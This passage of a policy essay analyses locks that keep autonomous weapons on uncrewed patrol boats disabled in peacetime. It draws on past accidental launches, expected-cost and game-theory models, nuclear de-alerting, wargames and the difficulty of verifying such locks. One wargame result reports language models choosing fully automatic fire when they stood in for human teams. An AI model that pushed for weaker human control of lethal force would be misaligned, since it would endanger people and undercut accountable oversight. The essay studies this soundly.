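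The air force later gave a fuller explanation to the Delhi High Court, where one of the three was challenging his dismissal. It said the missile's combat connectors "remained connected to the junction box" (Negi, 2024, *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan*). The launch vehicle was due to travel by road as part of an inspection, and the convoy commander should have made sure the connectors on every loaded missile were unplugged before it moved. Being connected does not by itself launch a missile, so someone or something must also have sent a launch command.

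This account comes from one side in a lawsuit. No military trial has tested the evidence, because the government decided that a court martial would be "inexpedient", according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation* reports that the government's own lawyer told the judges the launch "could have led to a situation of war".

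### The Stark's unused defences

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark as it patrolled the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire a shot or use any countermeasure.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, whose report the US Navy (2018) later released with the opinions blacked out. Sharp's team found that the Phalanx gun, the ship's last defence against missiles, was in "stand-by" throughout the attack. The crew armed the chaff launchers, which release a cloud of metal strips to confuse a missile's radar, only seconds before the first hit.

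The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account of the gun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile struck. The investigators' version is probably more reliable, because they compared many witnesses' statements with recorded radio traffic. Brindel also told reporters he had been in the command centre during the attack, whereas the investigators found he had been in his cabin. In both accounts, the gun was not in automatic mode.

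Brindel kept it that way to reduce the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft, and he accepted a slower defence as a result. A peacetime lock has the same purpose. The slower defence hardly mattered on a quiet evening, but the Stark's crew had very little time once the attack began. The jet turned towards the ship at about 21:05, and nobody in the command centre noticed until about 21:07, when the officer on watch saw the turn and the jet fired its first missile. The missile hit at about 21:09.

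The crew had wasted much of the earlier warning. Brindel had learned of the jet at about 20:15 and told the watch to keep a close eye on it. The Phalanx operator left for the toilet at about 20:50 and had not returned when the missiles hit. At 21:03 a sailor asked to send the jet a standard warning, and the officer on watch told him to wait. No one was operating the weapons control console, and when an officer went to use it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair.

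The rules of engagement gave the captain the right and the duty to defend his ship, including against an imminent attack, and stated that American forces did not intend to "absorb a first attack". Brindel told reporters that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly and that he could fire only if they showed hostile intent. But briefers had told the ship's officers how to recognize the flight pattern of an Iraqi attack and warned them that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

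Sharp concluded that the combat system could have prevented the first hit if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Switching the Phalanx to automatic might not have been enough, however. The gun had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March. It was also mounted near the stern, while the missiles came from about 30 degrees off the bow, so the ship's structure may have blocked its aim. The crew never turned the ship to give it a clear shot.

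### What the settings caused and what the crews caused

| Incident | Deaths | Part played by the setting or safeguard | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | 37 | The Phalanx could not fire until someone changed its mode | The watch assumed the jet was harmless and left consoles empty |
| Saratoga, 1992 | 5 | None of the safeguards failed, but one sailor could open them on a spoken order | Officers did not explain the drill or understand the words they were approving |
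| Taiwan, 2016 | 1 | One choice of mode separated a simulation from a launch | A petty officer worked alone, and his superiors did not enforce the procedure |
| BrahMos, 2022 | 0 | The connectors protected the missile only if someone unplugged them | The convoy commander did not make sure that anyone had |

In the three accidental launches, people on the spot could remove every barrier themselves. A lock that needed a signed wartime authorization from outside the unit would probably have stopped all three, since headquarters would not have sent one for a drill, a test or a road trip. That is still only a guess, because a crew that worked with such a lock every day might have found a way round it, as crews do with passwords. Even so, the launches are better evidence for a peacetime lock than any of the proposals for one.

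The same lock would have made matters worse on the Stark if it had covered the Phalanx. The crew failed to change one setting in two minutes, and calling headquarters would have taken longer. However, leaving the gun permanently in automatic mode might have endangered the civilian and military aircraft that flew over the Gulf every day. A crew could reasonably keep it out of automatic mode if someone was sitting at the console, ready to switch it.

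The US Navy had to weigh the same two risks after the Saratoga accident. It ordered crews to remove some of the parts needed to fire Sea Sparrow missiles, about as strong a lock as possible. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992) reports that commanders could keep the system working on selected ships that needed it for self-defence. Dozens of American warships relied on these missiles to defend against sea-skimming missiles and fast boats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths*.

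None of the four incidents involved modern machine learning. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx follows fixed rules based on an object's speed and direction. A navy therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often image-recognition software would mistake a ferry for a destroyer, or to predict whether an update would introduce a new kind of error.

The same human and mechanical failures could happen with an armed boat. Its operators could confuse a drill with a battle, select the wrong mode, leave a cable connected or be away from the console when an attack came. Taiwan's missile also resembles the boat's hunting mode in that, after someone launched it by mistake, it hit the ship it happened to find.

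### When the risk of waiting outweighs the risk of unlocking

A key holder who hears that an attack may have begun can make two mistakes. He can keep the lock closed during a real attack, or open it when there is none. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *M* the cost of a missed defence and *F* the cost of a false engagement. In the simplest version, the expected cost of staying locked is *pM*, and the expected cost of unlocking is (1 − *p*)*F*. He should unlock when

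*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a missed defence, the key holder should wait until he is at least 90% sure that hostilities have begun before unlocking the autonomous mode. That ratio might suit the hunting mode. For missile defence, a missed defence may be nine times as bad as a false engagement, which would lower the threshold to 10%.

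A good threshold does not help if the estimate of *p* is wrong. The Stark's watch officer gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an attack, so his estimate of *p* was close to zero, and he would not have switched the gun to automatic even at a threshold of 10%.

The simple rule also assumes that unlocking always causes a false engagement if there is no attack, and always saves the ship if there is one. Suppose the unlocked mode has a 1-in-100 chance of attacking the wrong ship during a false alarm, and an even chance of stopping a real attack. If losing the ship counts as a harm of 1 and attacking the wrong ship as a harm of 9, the expected harm from unlocking in a false alarm is 0.09 and the expected benefit in a real attack is 0.5. The probability of attack needed to justify unlocking then drops from 90% to about 15% (0.09/0.59). If the true chance of attacking the wrong ship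 is 1 in 10, the threshold should be about 64%, so a key holder who trusts the software too much will unlock it much too early.

A crisis changes the costs. These figures are invented, and use the simple version of the rule for the hunting mode.

| Situation | Cost of a missed defence | Cost of a false engagement | Unlock if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet peacetime | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Crisis, counting only the greater danger of losing the fleet | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
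| Crisis, also counting the greater danger of starting a war | 3 | 27 | 0.90 |
| War already under way | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

A crisis also changes *p*, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the boats' radio link fails, and such a failure is 100 times as likely during an attack as on a night without one. In a quiet month, the chance of an attack on a given night might be 1 in 1,000. The failure raises it to about 9%, so the key holder should wait. In a crisis, the chance might already be 1 in 20, and the same failure would raise it to about 84%.

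At 84%, a fleet commander who considers only the risk of losing his ships would unlock the hunting mode, because his threshold is 75%. A head of government who also considers the risk of starting a war would wait, because that raises the threshold to 90%. They could make different decisions even if they agreed about the evidence, which is another reason to give the key to someone accountable for starting a war as well as for losing ships.

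Both might be overestimating the risk of an attack. Navies hold more exercises and do more jamming in a crisis, so a failed link is weaker evidence of an attack then. If a failed link were only 20 times as likely during an attack as without one, *p* would be about 51%, and both should keep the lock closed.

### How the risk adds up over a year

Small risks of a false engagement add up across a fleet, just as small risks of accidental unlocking do. Suppose, for illustration, that a navy keeps 1,000 boats unlocked all year and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per day of a false engagement. The navy would average 3.65 false engagements a year (1,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000).

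Suppose a lock makes false engagements 1,000 times less likely while it is closed, and the navy opens it for 15 days a year.

| Period | Days | Daily chance per boat | Expected false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 350 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0035 |
| Unlocked | 15 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 |
| Whole year | 365 | | 0.1535 |

The lock reduces the yearly total by about 96%, and nearly 98% of the remaining risk falls in the 15 days when the lock is open. Making the closed lock another thousand times more effective would hardly change the total. Opening it for five days instead of 15 would cut the total to about 0.054.

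The assumed lock may be more reliable than a real one would be. The US Navy said in 1992 that it had used the Sea Sparrow for more than 17 years without a similar accident. If about 50 ships carried it throughout that time, which is a guess, the Saratoga launch was one accident in roughly 310,000 ship-days. A lock that did no better than those switches and plugs would allow about 1.1 false engagements in the 350 locked days, over 300 times the figure in the table. One accident is a poor basis for a rate, but it suggests that a navy should not simply assume a thousandfold improvement.

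The 15 open days could also be more dangerous than the table assumes, because ships would be hiding and crews would expect an attack at any moment. In December 2024 the United States lost a fighter over the Red Sea in an incident that U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists as friendly fire involving the cruiser Gettysburg. If combat conditions made each boat ten times as likely to attack the wrong target, the navy should expect 1.5 false engagements in those 15 days.

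With machine-learning software, the mistakes might also come all at once. The sailor in Taiwan launched one missile, but 1,000 boats running the same program could all misread the same new paint scheme or decoy. An expected total of 0.15 false engagements could mean a 15% chance of one, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 150 on the same night. A government could find 150 much harder to explain as an accident.

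These totals leave out the missed defences that a lock might cause. In the example, the lock prevents about 3.5 false engagements a year. If each is nine times as bad as a missed defence, that is equivalent to preventing about 31 missed defences a year. A surprise attack that caught all 1,000 boats locked might cause 1,000 missed defences, so the lock is worth having only if the chance of such an attack is below about 3% a year. If operators could still save half of the boats by approving shots themselves, the limit would rise to about 6%.

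## Whether the line between peace and war holds in a crisis

The calculations so far have treated the chance of an attack as if it were the chance of a storm. But a rival government decides whether to attack, and its decision may depend on what it thinks the boats in the strait are about to do. A peacetime lock could therefore change the danger it is meant to guard against. A critic could argue like this:

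1. In a crisis, the fleet that is ready first has an advantage.
2. Unlocking takes time, and an enemy may be able to block it.
3. Each side therefore wants to unlock early, while it still can.
4. The other side sees this happening, or suspects it, and does the same.
5. Both locks are then open before anyone has attacked, and one boat's mistake can start the war.

If every step holds, the lock would keep the autonomous modes closed only in years when nobody wanted to use them.

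### Testing each step

Naval history supports the first step. In the CNAS report *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the retired submarine captain Thomas Shugart argues that in the missile age the side that attacks effectively first has tended to win at sea. A smaller navy that fires a surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes. Shugart adds that China's navy relies heavily on missiles and that Chinese doctrine favours sudden attack.

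But a navy can strike first without unlocking first. If it is planning a surprise attack, it has time for people to choose every target, so it can fire its opening salvo with the autonomous modes locked. Those modes become more valuable later, when the surviving ships have scattered and jamming has cut the radio links. The lock therefore hinders an attacker little and a defender more, so a government can reasonably fear being caught with its boats locked. A government that unlocks its boats may only be preparing to defend itself, although its rival may not believe that.

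The second step holds for most designs, because the key holders may need minutes or hours to agree and heavy jamming may block their order. A navy that could not unlock its weapons after the first attack would have good reason to unlock them before it. Pre-delegating the authority to unlock would make waiting less risky, for the reason Yarynich gave in defending Perimeter, and so would keeping enough boats outside the range of jamming.

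A government that fears unlocking too late may still decide against unlocking early, because the boats could start a war it hopes to avoid. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, points out that people can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don’t start a war", but machines cannot. Leaders who send autonomous weapons into a crisis limit their own options, since the weapons will follow their programming in situations that nobody foresaw. However, the report also warns that the pressure to rush new technology into use is greatest just before and during a war, when each side fears that the other will use it first.

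The other side might not notice that the autonomous modes had been unlocked. CNAS lists the choice between remote and autonomous operation among the facts that a rival probably could not verify. An unnoticed unlocking can't provoke a rival, but a government that cannot see its rival's settings has to guess, and in a crisis it may assume that the autonomous modes are already unlocked.

The last step, from unlocking to war, is the weakest. Someone still has to switch on an unlocked boat's hunting mode, the boat has to attack the wrong ship, and the victim's government has to respond with force and not just a protest. People who fear such a spiral often cite July 1914, when Russia's mobilization led Germany to mobilize, and the German war plan went straight from mobilization to invasion. Yet Shugart notes that many historians now think Germany's leaders wanted a war and found a reason for it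 that summer. He finds that few major wars have grown out of accidents, though there have been close calls. That history comes from crises in which people chose the targets, so it may be a poor guide to a strait full of weapons that choose their own.

### Two navies deciding whether to unlock

A simple model shows when fear alone is enough to make a navy unlock its weapons' autonomous modes. Suppose two navies must each decide whether to keep those modes locked, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

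| | Navy B stays locked | Navy B unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Navy A stays locked** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Navy A unlocks** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both navies do best when both stay locked, because an accidental war is then least likely. A navy that unlocks alone gains a military advantage but runs a greater risk of an accident, so its payoff is 3. The navy that stays locked may lose its fleet, so its payoff is 0.

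Let *q* be the probability that B stays locked. If A stays locked, it can expect 4*q*. If it unlocks, it can expect 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is 2 + *q*. Staying locked is at least as good when

4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which is the same as *q* ≥ 2/3.

Neither navy in this model wants a war, or even to be the only one with its weapons' autonomous modes unlocked. Both may unlock them anyway if each thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it can settle with both sides locked or both unlocked, depending on how much they trust each other.

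Small doubts can combine to break that trust. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has already decided to unlock whatever happens. That leaves *q* at 0.8, so A should stay locked. Suppose A also thinks that, if B has not already decided, there is a 20% chance that B will unlock out of fear of A. Then *q* falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and A should unlock, although neither doubt alone would have been enough. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

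If the payoff for unlocking alone rises from 3 to 5, trust no longer helps. A gets 5 instead of 4 by unlocking when B stays locked, and 2 instead of 0 when B unlocks, so it should unlock whatever it believes about B. The same is true for B, so both get 2, when both could have had 4 by staying locked. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Countries can sometimes co-operate in it if they expect to face each other many more times, but an admiral who expects to lose his fleet that night may give little weight to future encounters.

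Several technical facts could move these payoffs.

| Technical fact | Change in payoffs | Stay locked if the chance that the other side does so is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 67% |
| Missile defence stays available, so locked ships can protect themselves | The side left locked gets 1, not 0 | 50% |
| The navy can also unlock reliably after an attack, despite jamming | The side left locked gets 1.5, not 0 | 33% |
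| Unlocked boats often attack the wrong ship | A lone unlocker gets 2, not 3; if both unlock, each gets 1, not 2 | 33% |
| Unlocked boats find and sink warships very efficiently | A lone unlocker gets 3.5, not 3 | 80% |
| Unlocked boats can destroy most of a locked fleet before it responds | A lone unlocker gets 5, not 3 | Never |

A navy can keep its missile defence available and make late unlocking more reliable without any agreement with its rival. Both steps give the navy less reason to unlock early, so the rival should have less reason to expect it to.

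Unreliable boats endanger their owner, which gives it a reason to keep them locked. As better software improves the hunting mode, a navy gains more by unlocking it before its opponent does, so a lock that held with early boats might fail with later ones.

In the model, each navy makes one choice at a single moment. A real government could unlock a few boats, watch what happened and lock them again, usually while its diplomats were talking to the other side.

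### The same argument about nuclear weapons

Officials and scholars have had a similar argument about nuclear missiles since the end of the Cold War. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2012), a study for a United Nations research institute, Hans Kristensen and Matthew McKinzie estimated that the United States and Russia together kept about 1,800 warheads ready to launch at short notice. Supporters of "de-alerting" want to build in a delay, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, so that a false warning cannot lead to a launch within minutes.

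The standard objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis it could lead to a re-alerting race, in which each side hurries to restore readiness because it fears the other will do so first. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review considered lowering alert rates further and concluded that this could make a crisis less stable, because an adversary might attack before American forces had finished re-alerting.

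Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought careful planning could remove the reward for going first. He set out a plan in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 with several American and Russian colleagues, including Yarynich and McKinzie. They argued that a country can safely take weapons off alert if enough of them would still survive an attack, and if both sides restore readiness in stages that give neither a decisive lead. In the two-navy model, this corresponds to a higher payoff for the side left locked.

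Kristensen and McKinzie reply that a race to raise readiness is already possible. Both countries keep part of their nuclear forces off alert in normal times and plan to raise their readiness in a crisis, for example by sending more submarines to sea. American bombers have been off daily alert since 1991, and officials have not concluded that the risk of a race to load them requires putting them back on alert.

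These replies are only partly useful to a navy with patrol boats. Nuclear planners can wait because a missile submarine at sea is extremely hard to find. Surface boats provide no such reserve unless the navy keeps some of them dispersed or well away from the strait. But the navy can accept more risk for the sake of calm, because it would lose ships if caught with its boats locked, while a country caught with its nuclear weapons off alert might lose its cities.

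In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that leaders had trouble controlling the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973. In May 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, who was in Paris for a collapsing summit, asked for a quiet increase in readiness. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff put American forces around the world on higher alert, and the public soon noticed. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command, apparently on his own initiative, sent his bomber commanders an uncoded message about their readiness, so Soviet listeners could hear it too.

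The same could happen to a minister who ordered a limited unlocking of the patrol boats. The order would pass through several headquarters, and a commander who thought it too cautious could carry it out in the most visible way.

The 1973 alert came during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On the night of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire in Egypt. Henry Kissinger and a few senior officials met at the White House, apparently while Nixon slept, and raised the worldwide alert shortly before midnight because they wanted the Soviet leadership to notice it. The next day the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force without American or Soviet troops, and the crisis faded.

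Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the Kremlin's discussions, later wrote that the alert surprised the Soviet leaders and that they chose not to respond with their own. They may never have intended to send troops, so it's hard to say how much the alert achieved. The Soviet Union does not seem to have matched the American nuclear alert of 1962 either. The two countries therefore never had a full re-alerting race, and it is unknown how one would have ended.

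### How a lock could calm a crisis

The 1973 alert suggests that the lock could also be used to send signals, which the critic's argument leaves out. If a rival can see the boats being locked and unlocked, a government can unlock them as a warning stronger than a diplomatic protest but weaker than a shot, then lock them again as a concession. A navy whose boats were always unlocked could send neither signal.

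Unlocking the boats would work as a warning only because unlocked boats might attack the wrong ship or fire first. A government that gave this warning would be deliberately accepting some of the risk the lock is meant to prevent.

A lock might also limit the damage from a clash and leave time for talks. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley on their disputed Himalayan border. At least 24 men died, including some from each side, but the troops fought mainly with clubs, stones and fists because earlier agreements restricted the use of firearms there. CNAS thinks those agreements may have prevented more deaths. Of the cases considered here, this is the closest to a peacetime restraint holding during a lethal fight.

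CNAS reports that cooperation has continued to unravel since then and that both sides now regularly violate the border agreements. The restraint lasted through one night of violence but weakened during the years of mistrust that followed. A lock in the Taiwan Strait might have to survive both a similar clash and prolonged mistrust.

The boats' lack of a crew may also help keep a crisis from escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation and argues that they could relieve pressure in a crisis, because a government that loses one finds it easier to de-escalate.

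Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because autonomous weapons reduce casualties, and so make fighting less politically damaging, they expect more low-intensity conflicts between well-matched rivals, any of which could grow into a larger war. Both arguments could be right. If each clash were half as likely to lead to war but clashes became three times as common, the total risk of war would rise by half.

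The half-rung argument covers only the loss of an uncrewed boat. If the boat attacks a destroyer by mistake, it could kill sailors aboard.

### What wargames have found

Nobody has tested a peacetime lock in a real crisis, so researchers rely on games in which people play governments. RAND, an American research organization, ran an influential early one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The scenario set China, the dominant power in its region, against the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four countries had autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, said the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would cause escalation at machine speed.

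According to a move-by-move account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States then launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI advisory system. American and Japanese ships, with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, then exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, while China watched and did nothing.

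China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

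Those were the first deaths, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that players had used different autonomy settings to show resolve. The second finding supports the idea that a government would treat the lock as a signal. The game gives less support to the claim that unlocking the autonomous modes provokes the other side, because the Chinese team did not react when the missile defences became autonomous. However, a fleet's hunting mode might have alarmed them much more than those defences did.

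Speed did not cause every step, either. The blockade confused the American players because they could not see its purpose, and the allied players themselves chose to sink the submarine. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, which is roughly what a locked fleet of uncrewed boats provides. In the game, though, the side closest to that arrangement lost the initiative to China.

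This was one exploratory game with one group of players, so another group might have stopped at the blockade. It is also from 2020, before the war in Ukraine gave anyone much experience of fighting with large numbers of drones.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment with many more players and a decision much closer to a peacetime lock. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the American president during an imagined crisis in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats were crowding an aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The group's commander wanted to use a new AI system that linked the ships' defences and could fire either by itself or with human approval. Using the system required the president's authorization, so the president was in effect the key holder.

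The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time, and told others that the figure was 70–85%. They also varied how well trained the crew was. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. This is worrying, because people should require much stronger evidence of an attack before they unlock a weapon that misjudges up to three threats in ten.

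The sample is large for a wargame but small for detecting an effect of accuracy. If the teams were split evenly, each accuracy group had 24 teams. A difference of 25 percentage points between two groups of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the advisers may have paid some attention to accuracy.

In the second half of the game, the president authorized the system whatever the team had advised, and a destroyer using it killed many Chinese militia members. After the accident, 94% of the teams that had earlier chosen aggressive options chose aggressive options again, while 65% of the teams that had earlier chosen restrained options switched to aggressive ones. The researchers counted even a surge in weapons production as aggressive, so these figures do not measure willingness to go to war. But they suggest that a government cautious about the lock might respond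 more cautiously when something went wrong.

The same study had language models, now obsolete, play the teams. GPT-3.5 chose fully automatic fire more often than GPT-4o did. If a key holder asked such a model whether to unlock the autonomous modes, the answer might depend on which model his staff had bought.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a player's account of a similar game, describes it from the Chinese side. The team had a defensive AI system that was 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, they decided to use it only if a human ordered each shot, the setting that a peacetime lock would impose. The writer adds that this was "not cautious enough, as it turned out". One team's choice is only an anecdote, but the players evidently thought they had an alternative to automatic fire in a crisis.

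The exercise behind CNAS's 2024 report examined whether rules agreed in calmer times would survive a crisis. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that CNAS ran it with the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the players faced a 2030 confrontation around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China was holding live-fire exercises and the United States had sent forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed craft. The organizers divided the players into groups and gave each a different set of safety agreements that the two governments had supposedly made beforehand.

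The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused. Shugart also warned that the agreements might be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. In his report, he recommends letting either side suspend most of them at any time, and predicts that limits countries place on their own lethal autonomy will probably be "swept aside under the pressure of large-scale combat". That prediction is compatible with a peacetime lock, which is supposed to open in large-scale combat, but the suspension clause would let a government abandon the restraint while there was still peace.

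The exercise, part of a short workshop, tested rules for encounters between uncrewed craft whose autonomous modes were not locked. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, says the participants included American policymakers, senior officers, AI experts and academics. Some had recently taken part in unofficial talks with China, but a game among these participants is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would do.

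In an exercise described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), players representing China acted more aggressively against an American security council run by AI than against one run by people, apparently in part because they thought the AI wanted to minimize confrontation. A navy known to keep its boats' autonomous modes locked until hostilities begin could invite similar aggression. However, the players were Americans, and the institute says they may have projected their own way of thinking onto China.

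Other games give less reason to fear a race. The level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on players' strategy in the randomized crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used games with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. Fear that an enemy had hacked their nuclear command system did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged some to automate the decision or delegate it in advance. If the result carries over to patrol boats, a navy that doubted its radio links might well unlock its boats' autonomous modes early, even though it might not attack early.

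More recent exercises have mostly addressed other questions. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought together more than 60 people for a scenario about AI in nuclear command (*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, 2025). In March 2026 the Atlantic Council ran a wargame on how useful autonomous underwater vehicles would be in a war over Taiwan, but it did not examine who should let them fire. A better test of the lock would give some teams locked boats and others unlocked ones, leave everything else the same, and compare how often the crisis ended in war.

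### When the war never clearly starts

Many confrontations stay between peace and war for years. Chinese government ships sailed close to the Senkaku Islands on more than 350 days in 2024. In June of that year, Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The Philippine government did not treat this as an armed attack. In these waters, autonomous modes would have been unlocked all year if tension were enough to open the lock, but not at all if it required a war.

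Keeping the lock closed would do little harm on most of those days, but a rival that understood it could take advantage. The rival might jam the boats one week and ram one the next, without doing anything that counted as the start of hostilities. The Russian drones over Poland showed how long lawyers and ministers could argue about how to classify a single night's events.

Graded unlocking would replace the single lock with several, each covering different targets and areas. One possible version for the patrol boats follows.

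| What the boat may do without approval for each shot | When this becomes available |
|---|---|
| Shoot down missiles and drones that are about to hit it or a ship it guards | Always |
| Return fire at a vessel that is firing on it | After an attack in the same area, for a few hours |
| Hunt uncrewed craft in a named area | After repeated attacks there, with a minister's consent |
| Hunt listed warships in a named area | After a major armed attack, with the head of government's consent |

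The permission to return fire resembles the "shoot second" posture discussed at the CNAS workshop, in which armed autonomous craft fire only if fired on. Shugart suggests that during a crisis either side could announce zones in which its uncrewed craft would carry no weapons. A locked boat could serve the same purpose without returning to port to unload its missiles, provided the other side believed it was locked.

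Grading should reduce the pressure to unlock everything early. A navy whose boats can already defend themselves loses less by waiting, and its rival has less to fear than if the whole fleet were hunting warships. Grading also limits the damage from mistakes. If, as assumed earlier, each unlocked boat has a 1-in-100,000 chance per day of a false engagement, a navy that unlocked all 1,000 boats for a 200-day confrontation should expect two false engagements. If it unlocked only the 50 boats in the disputed area, it should expect 0.1, or 0.5 if crowding there made each boat five times as likely to make a mistake.

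The grades of autonomy would be much harder to keep apart in practice, especially at sea. Fishing boats working for a rival navy might ram a patrol boat without firing, and the patrol boat's software would have to classify the ramming as an attack or as something less. A rival that could not tell which grade was unlocked might assume the highest. Even the purely defensive grade can help an attacker, because a fleet with excellent missile defence has less to fear from retaliation.

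Adding more grades also creates more occasions to move up a grade. Each incident in a long confrontation gives commanders a reason to ask for the next permission, and a minister who has already let the boats return fire may see letting them hunt uncrewed craft as a small further step. No similar event prompts a move back down, because a quiet month can always look like the calm before an attack. Permissions could be made to expire, so that the boats drop a grade after, say, 14 days without an attack. A rival could then keep the boats at a high grade by attacking once a fortnight, but it would risk return fire each time.

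## Whether an adversary can tell that the weapons are locked

A peacetime lock can prevent accidents even if no foreign navy knows about it, but it can calm a rival only if the rival believes that the boats are locked. In the two-navy model, modest doubt about this was enough to make both sides unlock. To convince its rival, a government needs evidence, which is hard to provide for a software setting.

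### Why a rival cannot see the setting

A photograph of the patrol boat shows its hull, antennas and missile launcher, which look the same whether the hunting mode is locked or authorized. Two physicists, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), wrote about this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons. They thought inspectors could easily check a ban on all armed vehicles without crews, because such vehicles have no room for people. A treaty that allowed remote control would be much harder to check, since a software switch might be all that separates a remotely controlled weapon from an autonomous one. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

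Even if a rival's inspectors could read the boat's program, the owner could change it after they left. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is far quicker than building another missile. A peacetime lock is even harder to verify than a ban because it is designed to open at short notice, so a rival whose inspectors find the boat locked one day does not know whether it is still locked the next.

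Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a device on each weapon could monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. But a routine update just before a conflict might trigger an alert and convince the other side that the owner was cheating. Engineers could also build the permitted behaviour into hardware, such as read-only memory, but that suits a permanent ban better than a lock that has to open.

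The separate firing circuit might be the best part of the boat to show inspectors, because it would reveal nothing about how the boat recognizes targets. They would still have to make sure that the computer had no other way to fire the missiles.

A rival could also try to find out by provoking the boat. According to CNAS's 2024 report, a country may harass an uncrewed craft to see how it is programmed to react. If the boat doesn't fire, it may be locked, or it may be unlocked but not have recognized a target. If it fires, the rival learns that it is unlocked but may lose a ship.

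### What inspectors would learn besides the setting

The navy has good reason to keep inspectors away from the boat's software. The program that controls the hunting mode also contains the rules for telling a destroyer from a ferry, and a rival who read those rules could learn how to disguise a destroyer as a ferry.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In the paper's model, one state might arm secretly and another wants to be sure that it has not. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

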